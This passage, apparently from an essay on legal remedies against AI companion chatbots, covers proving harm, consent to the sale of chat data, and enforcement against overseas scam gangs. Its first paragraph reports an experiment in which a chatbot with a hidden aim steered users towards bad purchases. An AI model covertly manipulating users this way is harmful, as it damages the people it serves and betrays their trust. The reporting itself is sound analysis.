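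In Sabour and colleagues' experiment on imaginary purchases, 61.4 per cent of people moved towards bad options with a chatbot that had a hidden aim, compared with 28.3 per cent with a neutral one. The difference is about 54 per cent of the higher figure. That only just supports the claim that manipulation probably caused a given person's choice, even though the experiment was randomised and the chatbot was built to steer people towards bad options. A real user has no control group, and research provides no comparable figure for a persona that is merely warm. The user's loss may also be hard to value, or may come years later from a company that bought the data.

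Consent gives companies another defence. Gumusel and colleagues found that few users read privacy policies, yet a sentence in one can decide whether a company may sell their chats. The US Trustee Program called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to document earlier versions and how it had told users about changes. Saubestre argues that a sale should at least require users to opt in. European law sets a higher standard for consent, but a company can sometimes rely on other legal grounds, such as needing the data to provide the service. Consent given to one company also might not protect its successor. *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that a bankruptcy sale might not override privacy duties under the GDPR or California law, and that buyers may face enforcement if the data was originally collected unlawfully.

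With criminals abroad, the problem is instead enforcement, since what they do is already illegal. The Italian regulator could fine American companies that offered their services openly in Italy, although Luka's fine came more than two years after the suspension. A gang in Myanmar has no registered office to write to, and it can switch to a new name and a downloaded model faster than regulators can investigate. In practice, authorities have to rely on the companies they can reach, such as the platforms where the gang finds its victims and the payment services that carry the money.
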